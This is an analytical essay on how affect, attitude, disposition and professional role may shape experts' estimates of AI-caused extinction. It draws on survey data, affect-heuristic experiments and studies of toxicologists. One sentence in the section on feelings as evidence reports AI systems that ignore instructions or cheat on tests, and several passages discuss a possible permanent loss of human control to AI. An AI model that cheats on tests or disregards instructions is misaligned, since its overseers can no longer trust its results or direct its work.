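# Affect, Disposition and Professional Role as Predictors of Expert Estimates of AI Catastrophe

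## What experts' catastrophe estimates are and how they are collected

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. People in the field often call it p(doom). Experts' estimates range from near zero to near certainty. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put his at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, regards any number as a wild guess and considers the event "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

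Experts can't calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because there are none, so they have to rely on judgement. Things other than evidence about AI can also influence that judgement, such as whether a person likes technology, generally expects things to turn out well, or earns a living building AI systems. Testing whether any of these factors predicts experts' estimates takes more than a simple correlation, because the estimates don't all refer to the same event.

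### The statements of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems act on human goals and values), soon did: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger was referring to the death of all humans, and his estimate covers future systems. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he rates the risk from current models as low.

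Other forecasts that circulated the same week were treated as comparable, although they measured different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's estimate beside one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2025 gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That description could cover outcomes well short of extinction, and the estimate had no time span. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, gave a conditional forecast without a number. If developers build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, after which "most people could die". Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he also saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss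 of control in the very near term.

People who accept a conditional claim as strong as Christiano's can still reach quite different overall estimates. One person might see a 90% chance of losing control if superintelligence is built without better alignment, but only a 10% chance that it will be built that way, which gives a 9% chance of losing control by this route. Another might agree on the 90% but see an 80% chance that it will be built that way, which gives 72%. They would largely agree about the technology but disagree about what companies and governments will do.

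Experts also give higher estimates for more broadly defined events. Scribner reproduced a chart of expert estimates, collected by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, of the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 on the present path. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, which would be more pessimistic than Hubinger's estimate if it referred to extinction. But "catastrophic harm" seems to include less severe outcomes, since the chart also gives 12.8% for false information, and few people think false information is that likely to wipe out humanity by 2030.

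An expert's estimates can refer to different outcomes and time frames in different interviews. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI, gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years in a conversation that Digital Watch summarised in *Are we creating alien beings?* Fortune has reported his estimate as a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humans once superintelligence exists. *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that on the BBC's *Newsnight* on September 9 he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate for the death of all humans, and said that 1% would be silly and that nobody knows how to calculate the number. By October he was again giving 10% to 20%, this time for extinction over the coming decades.

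These are different quantities, and a forecaster who had calculated them separately would probably not get nearly the same answer for each. Hinton does not claim to have calculated them. When Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the number rested on neither science nor research, Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and he compared the figure to a warning that a car has a 10% chance of overturning. On CNN in August, he had said that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

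Some people express alarm about AI without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and wrote in the same post that he did not know his probabilities on literal extinction. These posts therefore provide no figure for Wolfe or Coxon to include in a list of published estimates. Such lists cover only people willing to give a figure. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* advises readers to compare its entries with caution because conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary.

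### Affect, attitude, disposition and role

Hinton used "gut feeling" to mean a rough intuitive judgement of how likely something is. Psychologists use *affect* more narrowly, to mean a quick feeling that a thing is good or bad, as distinct from a reasoned evaluation or a passing mood. An *attitude toward technology* is a fairly stable favourable or unfavourable evaluation of technology in general or of AI. A *disposition* is a lasting trait, such as optimism or anxiety, that shows across many subjects. *Professional role* is the kind of work an expert does and for whom, such as academic research, industry engineering or AI safety research.

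Affect, attitude, disposition and professional role are distinct, though people conflate them in everyday talk ("she's a techno-optimist, she works at a lab"). Ines, an invented researcher, feels a flash of dread when she watches an AI agent work through the night unattended, which is negative affect. Her attitude is favourable, because her considered opinion is that AI has done more good than harm and will continue to do so. Her disposition is pessimistic. She scores near the bottom on an optimism questionnaire because she expects her grant applications to fail, her trains to run late and her bad knee to get worse. Her role is industry engineer, and she makes recommendation software run faster for a large retailer.

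Suppose Ines, who feels uneasy watching an AI agent work, puts the chance of catastrophe at 8%. If affect drives such estimates, hers should be higher than those of colleagues who watch the same agent calmly. If attitude toward AI drives them, hers should be lower than those of colleagues who think AI does harm. Her general pessimism would raise her estimate. The effect of her job is harder to predict because people choose their jobs, and someone who thought AI likely to kill everyone might not have taken hers. Separating these influences requires many people who vary in affect, attitude, general pessimism and job, and a separate measure of each. A survey item on whether AI will be good for humanity, for example, measures attitude toward AI but not general pessimism.

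### The AI Impacts survey

Public statements come from people who chose to speak, so finding out what AI researchers in general think requires surveying a large number of them. The main survey is run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before in six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 took part. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025, two years after the answers were collected. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but the journal article covers only 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the project, described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

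Each participant received one of three extinction questions at random. The general version asked for the probability that "future AI advances" will wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a similarly severe and permanent way. The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version added a hundred-year limit to the general version.

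Participants also estimated the overall impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last row below gives their answers for the worst outcome.

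| Question | People who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Overall impact, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median for extinction through loss of control is 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, and the right-hand column shows that their answers were similar. The share answering 10% or above was 51% for loss of control and 47% for the general question. Because people favor round numbers, that difference of four percentage points is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. This is a reason not to give much weight to a difference between a median of 5% and one of 10%.

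On the general question, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. The gap arises because an answer can be at most 5 points below that median but as much as 95 points above it, so a few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. For example, if ten hypothetical respondents answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.4%, with the two highest answers contributing 12 of those 16.4 points. If the highest answer rose from 70% to 100%, the mean would rise to 19.4% and the median would not change.

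On the overall-impact question, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. A newspaper can report that AI researchers see a 5% chance of catastrophe, or a 16% chance, from the same set of answers. Comparisons between groups of experts have the same problem, because a few very high answers can pull one group's mean far above another's even when the typical members of both agree.

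Worried people may be more likely to answer such surveys. Grace has an obvious interest in this being false, but she gives reasons that others can check. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried people in the sample, the true median would be the answer now at the 47.5th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

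That arithmetic covers people who dropped out. It cannot cover the 85% who never took part, because if all of them thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. The evidence about them is indirect. I think the strongest check in the FAQ is that participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they were worried about it. Academic and industry researchers also both had medians of at least 5%.

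The same check also gives a reason to doubt the survey. If people who have hardly thought about the matter give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be what people write down when a possibility seems real but remote. Grace and colleagues caution that their participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They also found that many participants who gave high probabilities to very bad outcomes gave high probabilities to very good ones too, which suggests wide uncertainty more than pessimism.

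### How the form of the question moves the answer

Some of the clearest evidence that framing affects estimates comes from the survey's questions about timing. Grace and colleagues asked half the participants for the probability that HLMI would be feasible within a fixed number of years, and asked the other half how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability. Logically, both questions describe the same curve, but participants given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Changing the wording from tasks to occupations had an even larger effect. Participants as a whole gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, they gave 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap.

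Answer format can have a very large effect on estimates of very small probabilities. College graduates who were asked about extinction in different formats gave figures almost six orders of magnitude apart, roughly the gap between 5% and one in 20 million. A likely reason is that people asked for a percentage tend to give a whole number, so someone who means "hardly any chance" writes 1 or 5. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that a respondent with little practice in probabilities might say 5% and mean something closer to 0.01%, or far less.

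The effect may be much smaller among AI researchers than among college graduates, because researchers handle probabilities at work. But the agreement among the three extinction questions does not rule it out, because the questions described different events but had people express the number in the same way. Superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. Their estimates could differ from those of AI researchers partly because superforecasters have more practice with small numbers.

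A response format that lowered everyone's estimate by the same factor would have little effect on the link between temperament and estimate. Experts would still rank in the same order, so any rank correlation with attitude or optimism would remain. A format that shifted some people's answers more than others' could distort the link. Suppose safety researchers, who discuss these probabilities often, give much the same answer in any format, while engineers who have never considered the question write 5% in one and one in a million in another. A comparison of the two roles would then depend on which format the survey used.

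In a 2025 survey of AI researchers led from University College London, O'Donovan and colleagues let participants answer in their own words, and few mentioned extinction. The survey was 53% larger than the one by AI Impacts, but its response rate was 4%, against 15%, and Grace rates its method as worse in most respects. Even if the response rates had been equal, the two results would not necessarily conflict. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so a researcher who would put the chance of extinction at 5% if asked may well write about a more immediate concern. The AI Impacts participants had such concerns too, and 86% of those asked thought the spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

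## The affect heuristic: how liking or disliking a technology shapes judged risk

In the 1970s psychologists began asking people to rate the risks and benefits of things like smoking, X-rays and nuclear power. The more benefit people saw in something, the less risk they tended to see in it, a pattern called the inverse risk-benefit relation. They rated smoking, alcohol and food additives high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays the other way round.

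The inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit is odd because real risks and benefits should, if anything, rise together. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) points out that a very useful technology may be safe or dangerous, but that society is likely to ban one that is dangerous and of little use. AI could be an extreme case, since the capability that would let it cure diseases might also make it hard to control. Yet *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports an inverse relation for AI as well, among both experts and the public.

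### From one feeling to two judgements

Finucane and colleagues explain the relation by what they call the affect heuristic. The words "nuclear power" bring images to mind, perhaps a cooling tower, a mushroom cloud or a city lit up at night, and experience has attached a good or bad feeling to each. When someone has to say how risky nuclear power is, consulting the overall feeling is easier than recalling and weighing accident records. A person whose feeling is bad answers that the risk is high and, consulting the same feeling, that the benefits are low. The shortcut is most tempting when the question is hard or time is short.

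A simple model shows what follows. Let *a* be a person's feeling about a technology, positive for liking and negative for dislike:

risk = r₀ − βa + error

benefit = b₀ + γa + error

Here r₀ and b₀ are the ratings the person would give with no feeling either way, so they represent the evidence. The positive numbers β and γ measure how strongly feeling pulls on each rating, and the errors are random. Suppose the feeling and the errors are unrelated to the evidence and to one another. The covariance of the two ratings, which is negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, is then

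Cov(risk, benefit) = Cov(r₀, b₀) − βγ·Var(a)

where Var(a), the variance of the feeling, measures how much it differs from case to case. The last term comes from combining −βa with γa. It is negative whenever feelings vary and pull on both ratings. So even if real risk and benefit are unrelated, which makes the first term zero, the ratings will move in opposite directions.

Suppose five people have the same evidence about a technology, but their feelings about it are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which gives a variance of 2. If r₀ = 5, b₀ = 6, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, and there are no errors, they rate the risk at 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the benefit at 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7. The covariance of their ratings is −1, even though they all have the same evidence. Feelings can also hide a real relation between risk and benefit. If the true risks and benefits of a set of technologies had a covariance of +0.6, the same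 spread of feelings would lower the covariance of the ratings to −0.4.

In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked the inverse relation to feeling, using American participants and hazards such as pesticides. People who liked an activity tended to rate it as safe and useful, while those who disliked it tended to rate it as dangerous and useless. The gap between the risk and benefit ratings was wider at both ends of the liking scale than near the middle. This fits the model, in which each extra unit of feeling widens the gap by β + γ.

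But the same correlations could arise without any feeling. Someone rating the risk of a vaccine might subtract its benefits and report the net risk. If risk and benefit are unrelated, and people subtract a fraction *k* of each from the other, the covariance between their two ratings is −*k* times the sum of the variances of risk and benefit, which is again negative. People who reason this way would also end up liking the technologies they judge favourably, so their liking would be a result of their judgements and not the cause.

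### Time pressure and one-sided information

Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to separate these explanations. The first used time pressure. Consulting a feeling is quicker than weighing pros and cons, so if feeling produces the inverse relation, hurrying people should strengthen it. Fifty-four first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. Twenty-eight of them had 5.2 seconds per item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

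Comparing different students' ratings of the same item is most useful, because real differences between technologies can't affect the result. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For nuclear power it was −0.30 under pressure and −0.07 without, and for alcoholic drinks −0.71 and +0.07. The correlation was more negative under pressure for 19 of the 23 items, but less negative for mobile phones. When Finucane and colleagues instead calculated each student's own correlation across items, the averages were −0.45 with pressure and −0.33 without, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

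With groups this small, a single item's correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so the figure for any one technology is unreliable. The time pressure was also mild. The hurried students spent about 4.4 seconds on each item, and the students with no time limit spent about 5.5. The experiment therefore compares very quick judgements with slightly slower ones, and gives little idea of what happens to the inverse relation after people spend a month reading about a technology.

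In the second experiment, 219 students at the University of Oregon read about either the risks or the benefits of three technologies. (The paper's method section gives 213 students, but its four groups add up to 219.) They rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. One group read that the risks were high, a second that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high, and a fourth that the benefits were low. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described a good safety record and federal regulators at every plant, but left out the benefits.

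After reading that text, the students on average lowered their risk rating for nuclear power from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Reasoning from the text alone would have lowered only the risk rating. Readers who relied on feeling would also raise the benefit rating, because the text would make them like nuclear power more.

The effect was much less regular in individuals. Each student rated three technologies, which gave 657 cases, and in 331 of them the text moved the rating it addressed in the intended direction. The affect heuristic predicts that the other rating will then shift too, so that a student who comes to see reactors as safer will also see them as more beneficial. The other rating moved as predicted in 45% of those 331 cases, did not change in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

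In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered repeat of this second experiment with the original texts and 1,552 online participants, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. The table gives the average change in the rating that the text did not address.

| What participants read | Predicted change in the other rating | Average change, in points out of ten |
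|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but the one for low benefit did not. Participants who read that a technology was of little use lowered their benefit ratings, as intended, but did not rate it as riskier. Two of the three low-benefit texts had failed in the same way in the original experiment. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about low benefit may not evoke much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom dangerous. If either is right, the model needs a small correction, because some information changes b₀ without changing *a*.

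Both teams also plotted the 12 average shifts in the rating that the text addressed against the 12 average shifts in the other rating. The correlation was −0.75 in the original study, −0.87 in the new American sample and −0.84 in the British one. Because each point averages over dozens or hundreds of people, these correlations are good evidence that the effect usually goes in the predicted direction, but they don't show that it is large in any one person.

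The replication does not establish whether feeling is the cause. Neither team measured whether the texts changed how people felt about nuclear power. Efendic and colleagues found that shifts in the first rating statistically accounted for shifts in the second, but they point out that a chain of reasoning could also produce this pattern. They also suggest that people may take "risky" to mean roughly "bad" and "beneficial" to mean roughly "good", in which case both ratings would express the same judgment.

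This last possibility matters for catastrophe estimates because a riskiness rating of 8 out of 10 can express dislike, alarm or a belief about probability. A 5% chance of human extinction is a narrower claim, with less room for dislike. None of these experiments asked for a probability, so applying them to experts' percentages requires assuming that feelings also affect probability estimates. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviews some evidence for this. In one line of experiments, a gift as small as a bag of candy put people in a good mood, and happy people were more optimistic about winning a lottery. In another, details of the situation changed how likely people felt an event was, even though credible experts had told them the probability. Feelings and associations can therefore affect probability judgments, although a lottery is very different from an AI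 catastrophe.

### Whether reflection weakens the pattern

One small study hints that careful thinkers rely less on the affect heuristic. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) asked 41 Swedish university students to rate 64 activities for risk and benefit, then calculated the correlation between the two for each student. The average was −0.54. The negative correlation was weaker among students who did better on three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known of these, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and most people first think, wrongly, that the ball costs 10 cents. The link between puzzle scores and weaker correlations barely held when the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

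Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, expected the same result from a far larger sample but found the opposite. They asked 3,228 Swedes about vaccines, pesticides, food additives and two uses of gene technology, and measured by questionnaire how much each person enjoys thinking. Among the 635 people who enjoyed it most, the correlation between judged harm and judged benefit to humans ranged from −0.39 to −0.60 across the technologies. Among the 500 who enjoyed it least, the correlation was positive, ranging from 0.34 to 0.44.

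The positive correlations may have little to do with technology. The 500 people who least enjoyed thinking gave every technology an average of about 7 out of 11 for both harm and benefit, so they rated vaccines nearly as harmful as pesticides. The questionnaire was long, with 16 questions about each of the five technologies. If some people ticked mostly nines and others mostly fives, answers to almost any two questions would correlate positively.

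The negative correlations among people who enjoy thinking are harder to explain away. They would be expected if thinking makes a person's opinions more consistent with each other. Sleboda and Lagerkvist connect their result to research by Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which people who were better with numbers disagreed more sharply about climate change and nuclear power. They also found a wide gap between harm and benefit ratings among thoughtful people with neutral attitudes, which a theory that traces the gap to liking and disliking does not easily explain. On this evidence, a reflective temperament does not guarantee that a person will avoid the inverse relation. Whether training and expertise protect against it is a separate question.

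Skagerlund and colleagues also tested whether the relation appears only because the same person rates both risk and benefit. One group of Swedish adults rated the 64 activities for risk, a second rated them for benefit, and a third rated them for both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.86 when the ratings came from different people and −0.85 when they came from the same people, so asking one person both questions isn't what creates the relation. Skagerlund and colleagues take this as support for the affect heuristic, since the first two groups could have been consulting similar feelings. But the activities ranged from taking cocaine and shoplifting to reading and drinking water. Cocaine really is more dangerous and less beneficial than water, so groups who judged purely on the facts would also have produced a strong negative correlation. In terms of the model,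 Cov(r₀, b₀) was probably negative for this list before feelings had any influence.

### Emotion, mood and considered attitude

The affect heuristic concerns how people judge a risk, whereas the risk-as-feelings hypothesis of Loewenstein and colleagues mainly concerns how they behave, especially when their fear doesn't match their judgement. For example, a passenger may know that flying is safer than driving but be terrified on planes and relaxed in cars. If the passenger relied on the affect heuristic, the terror would raise their estimate of the chance of a crash. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the estimate can stay low while the terror stops the passenger from flying. They accept that feelings influence judgements as well, so both accounts can be true, but they also hold that fear responds to things that don't enter into a considered judgement of risk, such as how soon the danger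 will arrive.

The affect heuristic is more relevant here than the risk-as-feelings hypothesis because an expert's catastrophe estimate is a judgement. The risk-as-feelings hypothesis gives reason not to infer that estimate from the expert's behaviour. Two researchers could both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but only one of them might lose sleep and change careers.

A mood isn't about the thing a person is judging. Someone can be gloomy because it has rained all week. The evidence on how moods affect the inverse relation is mixed. Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues found that a negative mood made it stronger. In the American half of their later replication, Efendic and colleagues found it slightly stronger among people who were feeling good, but few of their participants were feeling bad. A passing mood would probably raise a researcher's estimate in one interview and lower it in the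 next, whereas a lasting dislike of AI would push it in the same direction every time. Lasting dislike is therefore a better candidate for explaining why experts disagree for years.

Affect is hardest to distinguish from a considered attitude. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist who studied risk perception, argued in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2006 that much of what this literature calls affect is actually attitude. Researchers ask participants how good or bad they consider something, then describe the answer as a feeling. Sleboda and Lagerkvist, for instance, asked people to rate their general attitude to each technology from 0 to 100 and used the rating as a proxy for affect, though they advise caution in drawing conclusions from it.

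A considered attitude partly consists of beliefs about risk and benefit. Suppose someone studies pesticides, concludes that they do more harm than good, and therefore dislikes them. If people form their attitudes this way, those attitudes will correlate with their risk ratings, but only because their judgements of risk helped to produce the attitudes. In the model, *a* would depend on r₀ and b₀, and the correlation would not be evidence of bias.

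Finucane and colleagues could reply that they never limited affect to emotion. They define it as either a feeling state, such as sadness, or the goodness or badness that a person associates with a thing, and they are concerned with both. People can therefore use the heuristic without emotional arousal, by consulting a ready-made overall evaluation when they could be weighing evidence. A defender could add that neither experiment relied on an attitude scale, since one varied the time available and the other varied what people read.

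This reply works, but it concedes a lot. The experiments are evidence that an overall evaluation carries over from one judgement to another, which Finucane and colleagues compare to the halo effect, the tendency to credit something one likes with other good qualities. They are not evidence that the evaluation is an emotion, so the term "affect heuristic" goes beyond the results. Sjöberg's objection is strongest for surveys, which involve no experimental manipulation. If a survey finds that researchers who are enthusiastic about AI give low catastrophe estimates, their enthusiasm may have lowered the estimates, or they may be enthusiastic because they had already concluded that catastrophe is unlikely.

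Torbjørn Rundmo surveyed 1,450 people in Norway between 1996 and 1998 and found two separate dimensions of affect. Judgements of risk were associated with worry and concern, but not with affect in general. This supports Sjöberg's complaint that "affect" lumps too much together. It doesn't settle whether worry or the judgement of risk comes first, though, because worrying about a hazard is so close to believing it is dangerous.

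### Feelings as evidence

In the 1980s, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that feelings can inform a judgement and not only distort it. In their account, which they called affect as information, people treat a feeling as part of their reaction to the thing they are judging, and so as evidence about it. If they come to think that the feeling has an irrelevant source, such as the weather, they give it less weight or none, much as one would ignore a thermometer after learning that it had been sitting in the sun.

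Loewenstein and colleagues describe research suggesting that people often judge worse without the information their feelings provide. Antonio Damasio and his collaborators studied patients whose neurological damage blocked bodily reactions to a choice but left reasoning largely intact. These patients made markedly poor decisions about risk. Timothy Wilson and others found that asking people to list reasons for and against an option could lower the quality of their choices, apparently by crowding out their feelings about it.

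The model can be used to calculate how much weight a person should give a feeling. Suppose the feeling partly tracks the true risk, so that a = −r + noise, where *r* is how far the true risk lies above or below average. The β that minimizes the mean squared error of the risk rating is then −Cov(r, a)/Var(a). If *r* and the noise both have a variance of 1, the best β is 0.5. If the noise instead has a variance of 9, the best β is 0.1. A person should therefore give a noisy feeling little weight, but should ignore it completely only if it is pure noise.

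By the same reasoning, the best γ is Cov(b, a)/Var(a), where *b* is the true benefit. This is zero if true benefit is unrelated to true risk and to the noise. In that case, a feeling that reflects danger is a reason to change a risk rating but not a benefit rating. The experiments with one-sided texts therefore make the inverse relation harder to defend as good reasoning, because many participants who learned about risk by reading about reactor safety also changed their minds about benefits.

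How informative a feeling is depends on the experience behind it. An engineer who has run a chemical plant for 20 years may feel uneasy about a valve before being able to explain why, and that unease draws on hundreds of earlier occasions when something did or didn't go wrong. Nobody has that kind of experience of AI catastrophes. AI researchers may have seen many smaller failures, such as systems that ignore instructions or cheat on tests. Whether the resulting unease is informative about extinction depends on how much those failures have in common with one that would cause it, and experts disagree about that.

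## Feeling and affiliation among experts in other fields

Most participants in the affect experiments were students or members of the public. They knew little about reactors or pesticides, so it made sense for them to rely on feeling. Toxicologists know a great deal about how chemicals harm living things. Perhaps the most important principle of their field is that the harm a substance does depends on the dose. If expertise removes the influence of feeling, it should do so when toxicologists judge chemicals.

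### Toxicologists and tiny doses

*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes two studies of members of the British Toxicological Society. In the first, the toxicologists, like the public, tended to rate an item's benefit lower when they rated its risk higher, and the strength of this inverse relation was linked to how they felt about the item. In the second, the same toxicologists gave 30 chemical items, such as benzene, aspirin and dioxin in food, a "quick intuitive rating" from bad to good. They then judged the risk of exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator.

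Of the 97 toxicologists, 95 tended to give higher risk ratings to the chemicals they felt worse about, although at such doses every chemical on the list should pose a low risk and the ratings should therefore vary little. The median correlation was −0.50, so feelings statistically accounted for about a quarter of the variation in a typical toxicologist's ratings.

Some of that correlation may come from toxicology. In January 1994 a questionnaire was mailed to all 857 members of the society, and 312 completed it. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, report that 76% of them believed there is a threshold dose below which carcinogens that do not damage genes cause no tumours. Only 32% believed this of carcinogens that do damage genes. A toxicologist who puts benzene in the second group can reasonably think a trace of it riskier than a trace of aspirin, and will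 probably rate benzene as "bad" for the same reason. A correlation of −0.50 is also compatible with very small differences in judged risk, because it measures how closely two sets of ratings move together, not how far apart the ratings are.

The toxicologists whose ratings of risk and benefit had a strong inverse relation in the first study were also more likely to give risk ratings that closely followed their feelings in the second. Beliefs about thresholds don't explain this result as easily. Some experts therefore seem to rely on feeling more than others do, in more than one task.

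In the 1994 survey, 91% of respondents agreed that rationality suffers when emotions influence scientific judgements. Yet 27.5% said they would not drink their tap water if it contained a carcinogen at levels below regulatory concern. That might be a gut reaction, but a person could also refuse the water because bottled water is cheap and regulators make mistakes.

### Industry, government and university toxicologists

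Professional role predicts toxicologists' judgements too. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated much of the survey in Canada in 1993, where 150 of the 490 members of the national society replied. The British survey followed a year later. All three surveys asked whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals is enough to be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. The Canadian and British surveys also reported how toxicologists with different employers responded to the more general statement that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

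| Statement and country | Industry, % agreeing | Government, % agreeing | University, % agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans, US | 22 | 53 | 49 |
| The same, Canada | 42 | 56 | 58 |
| The same, Britain | 30 | 35 | 39 |
| Animals reliably predict human reactions, Canada | 68 | 68 | 72 |
| The same, Britain | 52 | 50 | 37 |

British industry toxicologists were more likely than academics to trust animal tests in general, but less likely to trust a positive cancer result from one. Their agreement fell by 22 percentage points from the general statement to the one about cancer, while academics' agreement rose slightly. In Canada, agreement fell by 26 points in industry and by about half as much in universities. Someone whose employer sells chemicals has a motive to hold both views, because most animal tests help a product reach the market and a positive cancer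 result can keep it off.

Someone can reasonably trust animal studies as a guide to most reactions but doubt a positive result for cancer. In Britain, 85.5% of toxicologists agreed that these studies overestimate human cancer risk because some effects occur only at very high doses. That belief is a reason for the doubt, but it doesn't explain why the doubt is more common in industry.

Experience could partly explain the differences between industry and academic toxicologists. In Britain, those in industry had done more product testing, while academics worked more with cells in vitro and had less practice in assessing risks. Selection could also contribute, since people who are comfortable with chemicals may be more willing to take jobs making them. After both surveys, Slovic and colleagues concluded that employer differences exist but that separating their causes would require research designed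 for that purpose.

The British ratings of 29 hazards suggest that self-interest isn't the whole explanation. Academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to rate workplace chemical pollution and prescription drugs as a moderate or high risk. The gap was also over 15 points for alcoholic drinks and suntanning. A toxicologist at a chemical company has no obvious professional stake in suntanning, so the two groups may differ partly in how risky they find the world in general.

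Gender accounts for some of the gap between academics and industry toxicologists, but probably not much. Women were more likely than men to rate 27 of the 29 hazards moderate or high, and they made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry toxicologists. If women were 20 percentage points more likely to give such a rating, their larger share among academics would produce a gap of only 3 points between the two groups.

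Chance could explain some of the individual gaps in the table. The Canadian groups had between 37 and 60 members, so the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 10 points. The gap between industry and universities on the cancer question was 16 points. In Britain that gap was 10 points, with a standard error of about 7. But industry ranked lowest on that question in three surveys, each in a different country, and chance is unlikely to explain that.

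### How attitudes affect the reading of data

Attitudes can strongly influence answers to general questions about chemicals, so Slovic and colleagues also gave the Canadian and British toxicologists results from two-year studies of bromoethane, an industrial chemical, in male and female mice and rats. They identified it only as "Chemical B". Participants rated the evidence of cancer in each of the four groups of animals. Only eight people in each country agreed with the American testing programme's expert panel on all four.

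When experts disagree in this way, their attitudes could influence their judgements. To test this, Slovic and colleagues averaged each person's ratings across all the hazards in the survey, from tap water to nuclear waste. In Britain this average correlated at 0.42 with the view that society has seen only the tip of the iceberg of chemical risks. Its correlations with technical judgements were much weaker. British toxicologists who rated hazards higher on average were slightly more likely to consider Chemical B a probable human carcinogen (0.14), and the significant correlations with technical judgements in Canada ranged from 0.16 to 0.24. These correlations account for 2% to 6% of the variation in the judgements.

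In Britain, professional experience predicted how people read the four studies at least as well. People who saw strong evidence of cancer tended to have spent more years doing experiments (a correlation of 0.19) and to believe that such studies allow reliable judgements about humans (0.28). In Canada, a statistical search through the survey answers found four that together correlated at 0.40 with how people read the studies, including being a woman and seeing a high risk from nuclear power. A search through dozens of answers will usually find some that fit by chance, so 0.40 is probably too high.

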